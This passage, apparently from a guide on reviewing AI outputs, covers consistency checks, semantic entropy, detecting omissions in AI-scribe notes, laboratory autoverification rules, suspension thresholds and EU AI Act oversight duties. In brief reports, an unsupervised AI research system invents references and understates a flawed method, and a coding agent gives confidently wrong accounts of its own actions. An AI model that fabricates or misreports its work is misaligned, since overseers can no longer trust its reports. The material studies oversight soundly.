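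A forecaster can also pass these checks without knowing anything. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of their ten checks. The same forecaster would pass all three checks in the example.

### How much inconsistency matters

A system's forecasts vary a little from one run to the next, so a reviewer needs some tolerance. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that someone could be sure of making by betting against the forecasts, whatever happens. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, under their betting rules, this is

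violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

They count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about what forecasts of 50% and 60% would give. The central bank forecasts of 40% and 70% give 0.011, so they narrowly fail. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also have a sum ten points away from 100%, but they give 0.057 because an error matters more in a forecast close to certainty.

Some checks are better signs of accuracy than others. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters built on eight language models from 2024 and found that the most informative check used conditional probabilities. For example, the probability of a cut multiplied by the probability that a cut is large should equal the probability of a large cut. Forecasters that violated this rule more also had worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news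 articles. For the check on an event and its negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so it was no guide to accuracy on the news questions. These correlations come from few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

More recent models still break the rules. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models and found that two were coherent to within about two percentage points on average, while three had persistent inconsistencies that rewording the questions could not explain. Within every model, large inconsistencies were a sign of inaccurate answers, so a reviewer has reason to look first at the forecasts that conflict most.

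The method used to get a system's probabilities also affects the result. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested the language model Qwen3.8-27B on statements and their negations. The average deviation from the rule was 0.29 when the researchers read the probability from the model's first token, and 0.12 when the model wrote it in words. A reviewer should therefore get all the forecasts in a set in the same way.

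### Repairing forecasts that conflict

Making forecasts coherent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, built a forecaster from the language model GPT-5.1 and a news search, and compared several ways of repairing its forecasts:

| Method | Reduction in rule violations | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest coherent set | 100% | 2.8% better |
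| Ask a language model to reconcile them | 100% | 4.0% worse |
| Average ten forecasts for each question | 42–53% | 6.6% better |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each | 82–90% | 9.3% better |

The most accurate method left some violations in place, and one of the two methods that removed them all made the forecasts worse. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. This suggests that a reviewer who finds a conflict should read the reasoning behind each forecast before changing any numbers.

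The same kind of test works on decisions. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. A reviewer can make one detail of an application worse and check whether the decision becomes more favourable.

### Asking the same question again

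A reviewer can also ask a language model the same question several times and check whether the meaning of its answer changes. Answers that differ only in wording count as the same. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think".

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over such groups:

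semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. A reviewer who sees only the answers can estimate p(c) by the share of answers in the group. Suppose that a reviewer asks ten times in which year a bridge opened:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten give 1932 | 0 |
| Seven give 1932, two give 1934, one gives 1929 | 0.80 |
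| Ten different years | 2.30 |

High semantic entropy is a reason to distrust an answer, though it doesn't show which answer is right. For longer texts, a method called SelfCheckGPT generates several versions and looks for sentences on which they disagree, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). The same paper notes that semantic entropy detects only confabulations, which are one kind of false statement.

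Repeated sampling misses errors that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked language models science and trivia questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer.

Each detection method's score is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four models, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where the model always gives the same wrong answer. Low scores are expected on these errors because the model looks at least as certain as one that is right. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on self-consistent errors, scoring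 between 0.53 and 0.75.

Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but they made about as many self-consistent errors (the same wrong answer each time) as smaller models, or slightly more. The models date from 2024, and the questions had short answers. If the pattern holds for newer models, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

### Asking a different model

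A different model is more likely to expose a self-consistent error. Llama3.1-70B, a larger model from another company, consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This result covers one pair of models and one kind of task, but it supports comparing answers from separately developed systems.

If the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and the reviewer still has to find out which. They can also agree on a wrong answer, as happened in those 9.6% of cases. Agreement is weaker evidence when both systems use the same underlying model, as Yorke's eight configurations did, or when both work from the same faulty document.

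### Writing one's own answer first

A reviewer who reads the machine's answer first may start to see the task the way the machine presented it. Writing an answer beforehand gives the reviewer something independent to compare with the machine's answer. For a number, a rough range is enough. A shop manager who had expected to sell 150 to 250 umbrellas would have questioned the earlier forecast of 500. For a text, listing the facts it should contain takes less time than writing a full draft.

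The reviewer's answer may also be wrong, so a difference between it and the output only shows that one of them needs another look. Writing a complete answer takes as long as doing the task, so it is worthwhile mainly where missing an error would have very serious consequences. Fox and colleagues tested a shorter version in software, which listed the facts a clinical note should contain before the list was compared with the note. They wanted to detect omissions, which tracing the note's claims can't reveal.

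### Why missing content is harder to detect

Fox and colleagues cite three published audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Organisations often check the scribes' notes with an AI judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. Fox and colleagues wanted to know whether these judges detect missing content.

One benchmark contains 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a correct note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy omits a fact established in the transcript, and in 202 it contains an added or altered statement.

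Removing a fact from a clinical note was hard because almost a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or because the note no longer read naturally.

All the judges were language models. The eight basic designs differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and whether the researchers asked it once or eight times. The researchers first measured how often a judge rated the faulty note below its sound counterpart, counting a tie as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

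In practice, a judge sees one note, without a sound version of it for comparison. One judge that gave scores caught 8.3% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the sound ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Another that gave yes-or-no verdicts caught 42.3% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 32.1% of the sound ones. Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes of both kinds.

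The researchers' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine, so the judge has nothing specific to look up when asked whether anything is missing.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Detection improved when the researchers replaced that question with many small ones. In their main procedure, a model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that matter, about 39 per note. Another model removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A judge then decides for each fact whether the note contains it. If any critical fact is missing, the software flags the note and names the fact.

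Using separate prompts for listing and checking caught 24.6% of notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. A cheaper version that combined both steps in a single prompt and gave the model more room to reason caught 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, but it produced only a score and did not identify the missing fact.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 notes have an omission (an invented share). At the measured rates, the methods would give these results:

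| Method | Omissions caught | Omissions missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, answered with a score | 17 | 183 | 52 | 24% |
| One question, answered yes or no | 85 | 115 | 257 | 25% |
| Fact list, with a separate check of each fact | 49 | 151 | 22 | 69% |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 74 | 126 | 50 | 60% |

Flagging notes at random would be right 20% of the time, and the single questions do little better than that. The fact-based methods raise far fewer false alarms for each omission they catch, but even the better one misses almost two-thirds of the omissions.

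Most of the gain came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact in the list. On a smaller held-out set of pairs, a judge with one open question scored 0.57 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts raised the score to 0.63, and also requiring a verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

The way the software combines these verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. On average, sound notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the percentage. At the same false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on this percentage caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%. Flagging absent supporting facts too raised the catch rate to 59.0% on the full set, but it flagged 35.7% of sound notes, since a good note can leave such facts out.

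Both methods missed nearly all the omissions where the note stated the missing fact elsewhere, such as a finding left out of the examination section but mentioned in the doctor's conclusions. The single prompt caught 4 of 57, and the rule about critical facts caught none. Some of these omissions may do little harm, but a doctor who reads only the examination section won't see the finding.

The benchmark's thresholds did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes, so an organisation would have to set its own. Human reviewers may not share the judges' weakness in catching omissions, because physicians in another study caught them about as often as other errors.

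### A checklist for a human reviewer

Presumably a person can follow the same procedure, but Fox and colleagues did not test it with people, and the catch rates above are for language models.

1. Before opening the note, read the transcript and list the facts that the note should contain.
2. Grade each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, using written definitions.
3. Look for each fact in the section where a reader would expect it, and mark it present, partly present or absent.
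4. Go back to the transcript to confirm every critical fact that is not fully present.
5. Flag the note if a critical fact is absent or incomplete.
6. Trace every statement in the note back to the transcript.

Suppose that a patient telephones a doctor about a rash, and an AI scribe writes this note: "Rash on left leg for four days. Leg warm to the touch. No fever. Plan: apply cream, and ask the pharmacist to check it against her blood thinner. Call back if the rash spreads." From the transcript (also invented), the reviewer has made the following list:

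| Expected fact | Severity | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Rash on the left leg for four days | Supporting | Present |
| Allergy to penicillin | Critical | Absent |
| Takes a blood thinner | Critical | Only in the plan, not among her medicines |
| No fever | Supporting | Present |
| Should call back if the rash spreads or she gets a fever | Critical | Partly, as the fever is missing |
| Had been gardening | Peripheral | Absent |

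The missing allergy is enough to flag the note. The incomplete advice is also a fault, because the patient may need help for a fever even if the rash doesn't spread. The software also missed the blood thinner, which the reviewer notices only by looking in the right section. The gardening doesn't need to be in the note.

Step 6 then exposes a commission error. The doctor could not have felt the patient's leg over the telephone, and the patient never said it was warm. The list would not have revealed this error, because it contains only facts that belong in the note.

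At 15 seconds per fact, checking 38 facts takes nine and a half minutes, and the reviewer has to list them first. Software could draft the list. In a test on consultations that the researchers had written themselves, their extraction software recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed, counting only the lists that passed an automated check. But a reviewer who relies on a drafted list won't look for facts missing from it, so comparing some lists with the transcript would be sensible.

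### When the reference answer is wrong

Evaluators usually score an AI scribe by comparing its notes with notes written by clinicians. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of these reference notes, from two public collections, with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, with an average of 10.7 such differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

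In the collection with more discrepancies, 56% of them, counting minor ones, were facts missing from the reference notes. A scribe that correctly recorded one of these facts could therefore lose marks for adding it.

The standard was strict, and a clinician may leave out a detail on purpose, so not every discrepancy is a mistake by the person who wrote the note. However, the researchers graded 345 of the 1,030 discrepancies in that collection as critical. A physician on the team reviewed eight of the corrections to the reference notes and agreed with all of them, but already knew the researchers' conclusions.

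When an output conflicts with a reference answer, the reviewer should check both against the source. The researchers had to do this before building their benchmark, and 17 of their 98 corrected notes still failed the strictest check.

### Agreeing on which faults are serious

The checklist works only if reviewers grade severity in roughly the same way. When two language models graded missing details without written definitions of the grades, their agreement was little better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.18). When two models used a rubric that defined the grades, kappa was 0.66.

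The rubric probably explains only part of the improvement, because the researchers also changed the models and the details between the two tests. The first test used two models from the same family on 171 details, and the second used models from different families on 683.

Two clinicians later split 32 findings between them and graded them with the same rubric. Their grades matched the existing ones in 25 cases and were one grade away in the other seven. One of the clinicians had no part in the study.

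Agreement was weaker on the facts that had triggered flags. A physician on the team graded ten of these without knowing the software's grades and called only one critical. After discussing the cases in context, the physician called six critical and considered all ten clinically important. An organisation that uses such a rule should have its own experts grade some of the flagged facts, because the definition of "critical" determines how many notes the rule flags.

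### The signs that developers go by

Many reviewers don't have time for all these checks and rely on quicker signs. Dhanorkar and colleagues studied this in the interviews with 17 developers mentioned earlier. All 17 used agents at work at least weekly, 12 of them daily. The researchers spent about an hour asking each developer what they did before, during and after a run, then grouped the answers into themes. They did not measure how many faults the developers missed, so the results don't show how well these habits work.

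Developers treated a good plan, as well as passing tests, as a sign of good work. They often drafted the plan with the agent, and several assumed the agent then followed it. One said they looked only at the plan and the final result and did not care what happened in between. But an agent can depart from its plan, and another developer estimated that the agent was confidently wrong about why it had done something about 10% of the time. A reviewer could make better use of the plan by checking each step against the finished code.

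Developers also skimmed the names and inputs of new functions, the agent's summary of its changes, or the list of files it had used, to see whether anything seemed unnecessary or missing. One asked the agent for a diagram of how data moved through the program. Such a diagram can make a large change easier to follow, but it is also an AI output and may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

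Some developers trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. The developer had read every line and thought the code looked right, but a newcomer to a language can easily miss a subtle mistake.

Another developer gave the same request to two agents and was more confident when their results were similar. The findings of Tan and colleagues give this some support if the agents run on different models. Two products can use the same model, so the developer would need to check which model each agent uses.

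How closely the developers reviewed code depended on what it was for. One let agents "run wild" on demonstration-only prototypes. Another, working on software that other systems depended on, read and approved every line. Corrections added to the work because an agent asked to fix one fault might change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review all of it again.

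## Rejecting an output and suspending a system

A reviewer who finds a fault can correct the output, rerun the task, discard the output or pass it to a specialist. If other outputs may have the same fault, the organisation may also have to withdraw some that people have already used, or suspend the system. Reviewers don't always act on the faults they find, since experts sometimes recognise an error and leave their rating unchanged.

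Suppose that a housing association uses an AI system to write letters telling tenants their new rent (an invented case). The best choice depends on what the reviewer finds:

| What the reviewer finds | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The letter has the wrong start date, and the tenant's file has the right one | Correct it | The reviewer knows the right answer, and the rest of the letter is sound |
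| The system used last year's rent table | Rerun with this year's table | The reviewer knows the cause and can remove it |
| The letter is for a flat that has stood empty since May | Discard it | Nobody needs a correct version |
| The tenant has an old contract that may limit increases | Pass it to a housing lawyer | The reviewer can't tell whether the letter is wrong |
| Forty letters based on last year's table went out yesterday | Withdraw them | Tenants may pay the wrong amount |
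| Wrong rents keep appearing and nobody knows why | Suspend the system | Any new letter may have the fault |

Correcting a letter is usually quickest, but one fault can be a sign of others. If the date is wrong because the system mixed up two tenants, the amount may be wrong too, so the reviewer should find out where the date came from before sending the letter.

To withdraw letters, the association has to know who received them and when the fault began. If the last fault-free sample was on Monday and the reviewer finds the fault on Thursday, the association should first recheck the letters sent in between. A small sample on Monday could have missed the fault, so it should also check some earlier letters.

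Suspending the system prevents further faults, but unlike stopping a single looping run, it also stops the correct letters, so staff have to write every letter themselves.

### Rerunning until something looks acceptable

Rerunning a task is tempting because it takes little time and money. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had an AI system carry out social science research from the question to the draft paper. Each run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost between $0.80 and $1.50.

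But every new attempt is another chance for a faulty output to get past the reviewer. If the system can't do the task at all and the reviewer catches 80% of faulty outputs, the chance that the reviewer accepts one within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and it approaches 100% as the attempts continue.

With p, c and f again standing for the share of faulty outputs, the catch rate and the false alarm rate, a reviewer who reruns a task until an output looks acceptable ends up with a faulty one in this share of cases:

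p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

For a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the results are:

| Share of attempts that are faulty | Average number of attempts | Share of accepted outputs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 18% |
| 90% | 3.7 | 67% |

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and the reviewer judges each one afresh. A tired reviewer would probably do worse. A long series of rejected attempts is therefore a reason to distrust the one that finally passes.

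One run in the social science study shows how a system can produce results that look more acceptable without solving the problem. The AI system was estimating how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation in the body by comparing rural and urban people. This comparison works only if the two groups were following the same trend before the scheme began, and a statistical test showed that they weren't. Early drafts understated this problem and treated analyses of restricted samples as possible fixes. The researcher in charge eventually refused to approve the insurance study.

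A reviewer can avoid the trap by setting a limit on attempts beforehand and rerunning a task only after changing something specific, such as the rent table. Asking the same question several times to see whether the answers agree does not carry this risk, because the reviewer looks at all the answers instead of picking one.

### Correcting without leaving a record

A reviewer who corrects a wrong rent without reporting the error helps one tenant. But the developers don't learn that there is a fault to repair, other reviewers don't know to look for it, and anyone counting faults will think the system is better than it is.

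The AI system's own log may not solve this problem, since it may show what the system wrote but not what the reviewer changed. A useful record includes the original output, the correction, the reason for the correction and the model version. Reviewers should also record discarded outputs and failed attempts, or people will be able to find only the accepted outputs.

### How laboratories release results automatically

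Clinical laboratories have long had to decide which results need a person's attention. Many use autoverification, in which software releases a result without human review if it passes a set of rules and holds it for a person if it doesn't. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, give professional guidance on these rules to Croatian laboratories. Under their rules, software holds a result if:

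- the patient's age or sex is missing
- the analyser (the machine that measures the sample) reports a problem, such as a clot
- the sample is in poor condition, for example because red blood cells have burst
- the value is outside a range that the laboratory has set, or is so abnormal that someone must alert the doctor at once
- the value differs too much from the patient's previous one

Laboratories can add rules for results that contradict each other. For example, direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it can't be higher than the total.

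In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022) applied such rules to about two million results from a Turkish hospital. Between 77% and 85% passed, depending on how the laboratory set the ranges. For LDL cholesterol, 42% of results passed when the laboratory used the normal range for healthy people, and 93% passed when it used the range that covered the middle 96% of its own past results. The wider range saves work, but it lets through a wrong result if the value is common among the hospital's patients.

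The researchers then had seven people review 328 patient reports, of which the software had released 255 and held 73. The reviewers would have released between 23 and 48 of the held reports, and would have held between 6 and 45 of the released ones. Measured against each reviewer in turn, the software caught between 53% and 84% of the reports that the reviewer would have held, and wrongly held between 10% and 16% of the others. The reviewers differed widely, so these figures are only a rough guide to the software's accuracy.

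A laboratory can also check a random sample of the results it released. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a trial in which software released 4,540 results. Two senior technologists reviewed 151 of them and found none that the software should have held. By the method used earlier for unflagged outputs, this shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the released results, or up to about 89, should have been held. In the three months after the trial, the software released 75.2% of 57,488 specimens. Reviewers checked 381 of the specimens it held and found that 36 (9.4%) had only crossed a range limit, while the rest needed a retest or further review.

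### Comparing a result with the patient's previous one

The delta check holds a result that has changed too much since the same patient's last test. Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it in 1974 to find samples that carried the wrong patient's name, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*.

Two results from the same person differ even when nothing is wrong, because the analyser is slightly imprecise and the body's levels fluctuate. The reference change value is the largest percentage difference that these two causes would normally produce:

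reference change value = √2 × 1.96 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa is the analyser's variation and CVi is the variation within one person. Both are standard deviations expressed as a percentage of the average. The formula includes √2 because the old and new results both vary, and 1.96 because 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations.

Creatinine is a waste product that doctors measure to check how well the kidneys work. Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, used a CVa of 2.5% and a CVi of 4.7% for it, which gives

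√2 × 1.96 × √(2.5² + 4.7²) = 14.8%

If a patient's last result was 80 micromoles per litre, the check would hold a new result above 91.8 or below 68.2. Yilmaz and colleagues preferred a limit that covers 99% of chance differences, so they replaced 1.96 with 2.58, which raised the limit to 19%. With that limit, a new result of 93 would pass instead of being held.

At the 19% limit, only about 1% of results from patients in a stable condition should fail. In a week of results from the researchers' hospital, with no errors added, 17% of 5,484 checks failed (21% for inpatients and 15% for outpatients). Most of these patients' levels had probably changed, since people have repeated blood tests when they are ill or under treatment. If one sample in 1,000 carried the wrong name (an invented rate) and the check caught every one, wrong names would cause only about one in 170 failed checks.

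The check works best for substances that vary little within a person but a lot between people. Rimac and colleagues recommend it for tests whose variation within a person is less than 0.6 times the variation between people. Creatinine varies by 4.4% within a person and 16.2% between people, a ratio of 0.27. For potassium, the figures are 3.9% and 5.3%, a ratio of 0.74, so two patients' levels are often close enough for a swapped sample to go unnoticed.

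### Control rules that stop an analyser

A faulty analyser can affect every patient's results, so laboratories also need criteria for stopping all releases. Staff regularly measure a control sample, for which they know the usual reading and its standard deviation. At the hospital that Ünlü Gül and colleagues studied, automatic release stops for all samples if a control reading breaks any of the Westgard rules, a widely used set of limits, or if there has been no control reading for 24 hours. Rimac and colleagues also recommend stopping automatic release after a failed control, and say that staff must be able to stop it at any time.

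A strict limit catches more faults but also stops more analysers that are working properly. If control readings follow a normal distribution, three typical limits perform as follows. The last two columns give the chance of noticing an analyser whose readings have shifted by two or three standard deviations:

| Stop if | Sound analyser | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one reading is more than 2 standard deviations off | 4.6% | 50% | 84% |
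| one reading is more than 3 standard deviations off | 0.3% | 16% | 50% |
| two readings in a row are more than 2 standard deviations off, on the same side | 0.1% | 25% | 71% |

The strictest limit would stop an analyser that is working properly about once in every 22 readings, and patients would wait for their results each time. Laboratories can combine the other two limits, which catches more faults than either does alone and still causes few false stops.

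### Detecting drift without a control sample

An analyser can go wrong between two control readings. Patient-based quality control uses patients' own results to check for this. *Optimizing moving average control procedures for small-volume laboratories* describes the simplest version, a moving average that software recalculates after each new result. One high result may come from one ill patient, but if the average of the last 20 patients rises, the analyser may be reading too high. The average of 20 results varies about 4.5 times (√20) less than a single result, so it can show a shift too small to see in one patient's result.

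Another version gives recent results more weight. It uses the same formula that the US forecasting centre used to update its estimate of a model's bias. *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* reports how many results such methods needed to detect an error as large as the laboratory's permitted maximum. For potassium, the median was 8 results if the readings were too low and 9 if they were too high. For creatinine, the medians were 20 and 86, and the worst case took 360 results. Averages work less well for creatinine, probably because a few kidney patients have very high levels.

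Yilmaz and colleagues avoided this problem by counting failed delta checks instead of averaging the results. For the latest 20 patients with an earlier result, their software adds one point for each rise of more than 19%, subtracts one for each fall of more than 19%, and divides the total by 20. Rises and falls partly cancel out when the analyser is working properly. The software raises an alarm if the figure is above +35% or below −30% three times in a row.

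To test the method, the researchers divided the week's results into 55 batches and made every result in each batch 15% too high, then 15% too low. The software detected the error in 106 of the 110 tests (96%). The median number of patients affected before the alarm was 34 when results were too high and 29 when they were too low. The laboratory would have to recheck those patients' results. The median time to an alarm was 18 minutes.

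The software also raised a false alarm in 8 of the 55 batches with no added error, or more than one a day. The researchers tested only one size of error and chose the alarm limits partly because they worked best in the simulations, so the method may do less well elsewhere.

### Where AI outputs differ from blood tests

None of these studies applied the laboratory rules to the kinds of AI output discussed here, so applying them to it is an inference. The general arrangement is easy to transfer. Software can release outputs that pass every rule, hold the rest for a person to review, and stop releasing anything when a control fails.

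However, the arrangement saves less work when each output contains many details. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, 71.1% of individual tests passed, but only 21% of sample tubes passed every test. If each of the roughly 38 important facts in a clinical note had an independent 98% chance of passing, only 46% of notes would pass completely.

An organisation can imitate a control sample by regularly giving the AI system cases with known answers. This works less well than in a laboratory. A badly calibrated analyser tends to misread all samples in a similar way, so one or two controls can represent the rest, but an AI system may calculate ordinary rents correctly and get every old contract wrong. The housing association would need control cases for each kind of tenancy, and it would still miss a fault in a kind nobody had thought of.

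The delta check suits systems that repeatedly produce a number, such as a credit score, for the same person. The organisation can measure the equivalent of CVa by running the same application several times. To find the equivalent of CVi, it needs past pairs of scores for people whose circumstances did not change. A free-text summary has no percentage change to measure.

Repeating a test is also more informative in a laboratory than with a language model. Much of an analyser's imprecision is random, so a second reading helps show whether the first was a fluke. But a language model may give the same wrong answer every time, as with the self-consistent errors described earlier.

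Drift detection can also be applied to outputs that are numbers or labels, but the average can shift because the cases have changed, even if the system hasn't. Laboratories have the same problem, so Yilmaz and colleagues excluded patients from the dialysis clinic. A housing association could exclude a newly acquired estate with unusually high rents until it knew what was normal there.

### A rule for suspending a system

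Laboratories decide in advance which control readings will stop an analyser. An organisation can do the same for an AI system by counting faults. Suppose that the housing association accepts a fault rate of 2% and that reviewers check 200 letters a week, chosen at random. They would expect to find four faulty ones. If the true rate is 2%, the probability of finding nine or more is

1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 2%

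where the sum runs from k = 0 to 8 and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters out of 200. Nine faults would therefore be surprising if the system were as good as the association requires, and it could reasonably suspend the system as soon as reviewers confirm the ninth.

The table shows how often this rule would lead to a suspension in any one week, compared with a rule that requires ten faults:

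| True fault rate | Nine or more faults | Ten or more faults |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 4% | 41% | 28% |
| 6% | 85% | 77% |
| 8% | 98% | 96% |

The nine-fault rule is good at detecting a fault rate that has tripled or quadrupled, but in the first week it usually misses a doubling to 4%. After three weeks at 4%, the chance that it has detected the change is 79%. A count below nine is therefore weak evidence that the system meets the 2% standard.

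The risk of suspending the system unnecessarily also grows with repeated checks. If the true fault rate stays at exactly 2%, the chance of at least one false suspension in 52 weeks is 65% with the nine-fault rule and 32% with the ten-fault rule. The association could respond to the first nine faults by having a person approve every letter while reviewers check another 200, and suspend the system only if they find at least nine again. This procedure would suspend a system with a true fault rate of 2% about once in 2,500 weekly checks, and one with a rate of 6% in 73% of them.

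The suspension rule can fail if reviewers correct faults without recording them. If they record only half the faults they find, a true rate of 6% looks like 3%, and the chance of suspension in one week falls from 85% to 15%. The association can also suspend a system needlessly if it counts every flag as a fault. With a false alarm rate of 10%, reviewers would flag about 20 of the 200 letters even if all of them were sound, so only confirmed faults should count.

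The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent. If one wrong entry in the rent table causes errors in nine letters, correcting the entry may be enough. The rule does not account for severity either. A single letter that wrongly tells a family to leave their home could justify suspending the system at once.

### When refusing to publish counts as a success

Rejecting an output can be the right result of a run, and Zhu and colleagues scored their experiment on that basis. They compared two versions of an AI research system, both built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the supervised version, fixed code prepared the data and did the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. In the unsupervised version, the model wrote its own code for the data and statistics and moved between stages without approval.

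The main experiment had 200 runs, 25 with each version on each of four datasets. Another 80 runs tested the two safeguards separately. Three experts, who were not told which version had produced a run, decided by majority whether the question was feasible, whether the method could support a causal claim, and whether the paper matched its results. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.67.

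| | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible question | 83% | 37% |
| Credible method | 65% | 31% |
| Paper consistent with results | 78% | 29% |
| Run counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

Invented references and other fabrications were the main fault in 21 unsupervised runs and 3 supervised ones. The gap in failure rates was largest on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where 88% of unsupervised runs and 16% of supervised runs failed. The researchers had predicted that supervision would help most with unfamiliar data. A search of PubMed, a database of medical research, found two publications that mentioned the Qing dataset, compared with 18,601 for the best-known dataset.

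In the table, 35% of supervised runs lacked a credible method, yet only 16% counted as failures. The researchers counted a run as a success when a person refused to publish over a flaw, reasoning that no unreliable claim went out. That scoring is a sensible way to measure harm to readers, but it doesn't measure how often the system does good research. If every run without a credible method counted as a failure, the supervised version's failure rate would be at least 35%, still about half the unsupervised rate.

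The paper doesn't report how many runs ended in a refusal, so readers can't tell how many of the successes produced a usable paper. A person who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero. Any organisation that counts justified refusals as successes should therefore also report how many outputs it refused and check whether any were sound. The record of a refusal would also have shown the experts which version they were judging.

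The 80 additional runs provide stronger evidence for the fixed code than for the human approvals:

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 failed | 7 of 20 failed |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 failed | 14 of 20 failed |

With human approval, 13 of 40 runs failed, compared with 21 of 40 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Fixed code reduced failures from 23 of 40 to 11 of 40. The researchers used only one language model and did not measure how long people spent on each approval or whether other people would have decided differently.

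Correcting a faulty output was sometimes a useful alternative to rejecting it. In a run about health insurance for Chinese city workers, early drafts claimed that joining the scheme made older people use more outpatient care. But people often joined when they retired, and poor health can lead to retirement, so illness could explain both the joining and the extra care. The final paper reported only an association and toned down its policy advice. Correction was enough in this case because the data could support the weaker claim.

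### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act gives legal backing to some of these powers for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. It mainly binds the companies that supply these systems. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must design the systems to give overseers the abilities mentioned at the start, from noticing anomalies to overriding outputs. Overseers must also be able to understand what the system can and can't do, decide not to use it in a particular case, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

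Meeting the last requirement takes more than switching the system off, because an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave some records in neither.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must also confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control or asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

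Article 14 doesn't specify a fault rate at which anyone must stop a system. The original wording of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If an organisation has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend the system's use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. The article doesn't require it to record a reviewer's corrections.

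These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

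## Estimating an error rate when the reviewers may be wrong

The housing association could count confirmed faults because a tenant's file shows the right rent. Where nobody can confirm the faults, an organisation has only its reviewers' verdicts. The share of outputs that reviewers flag is not the system's error rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed faults. In the first example of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer flagged 13.5% although only 5% were faulty.

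### Correcting the flagged share

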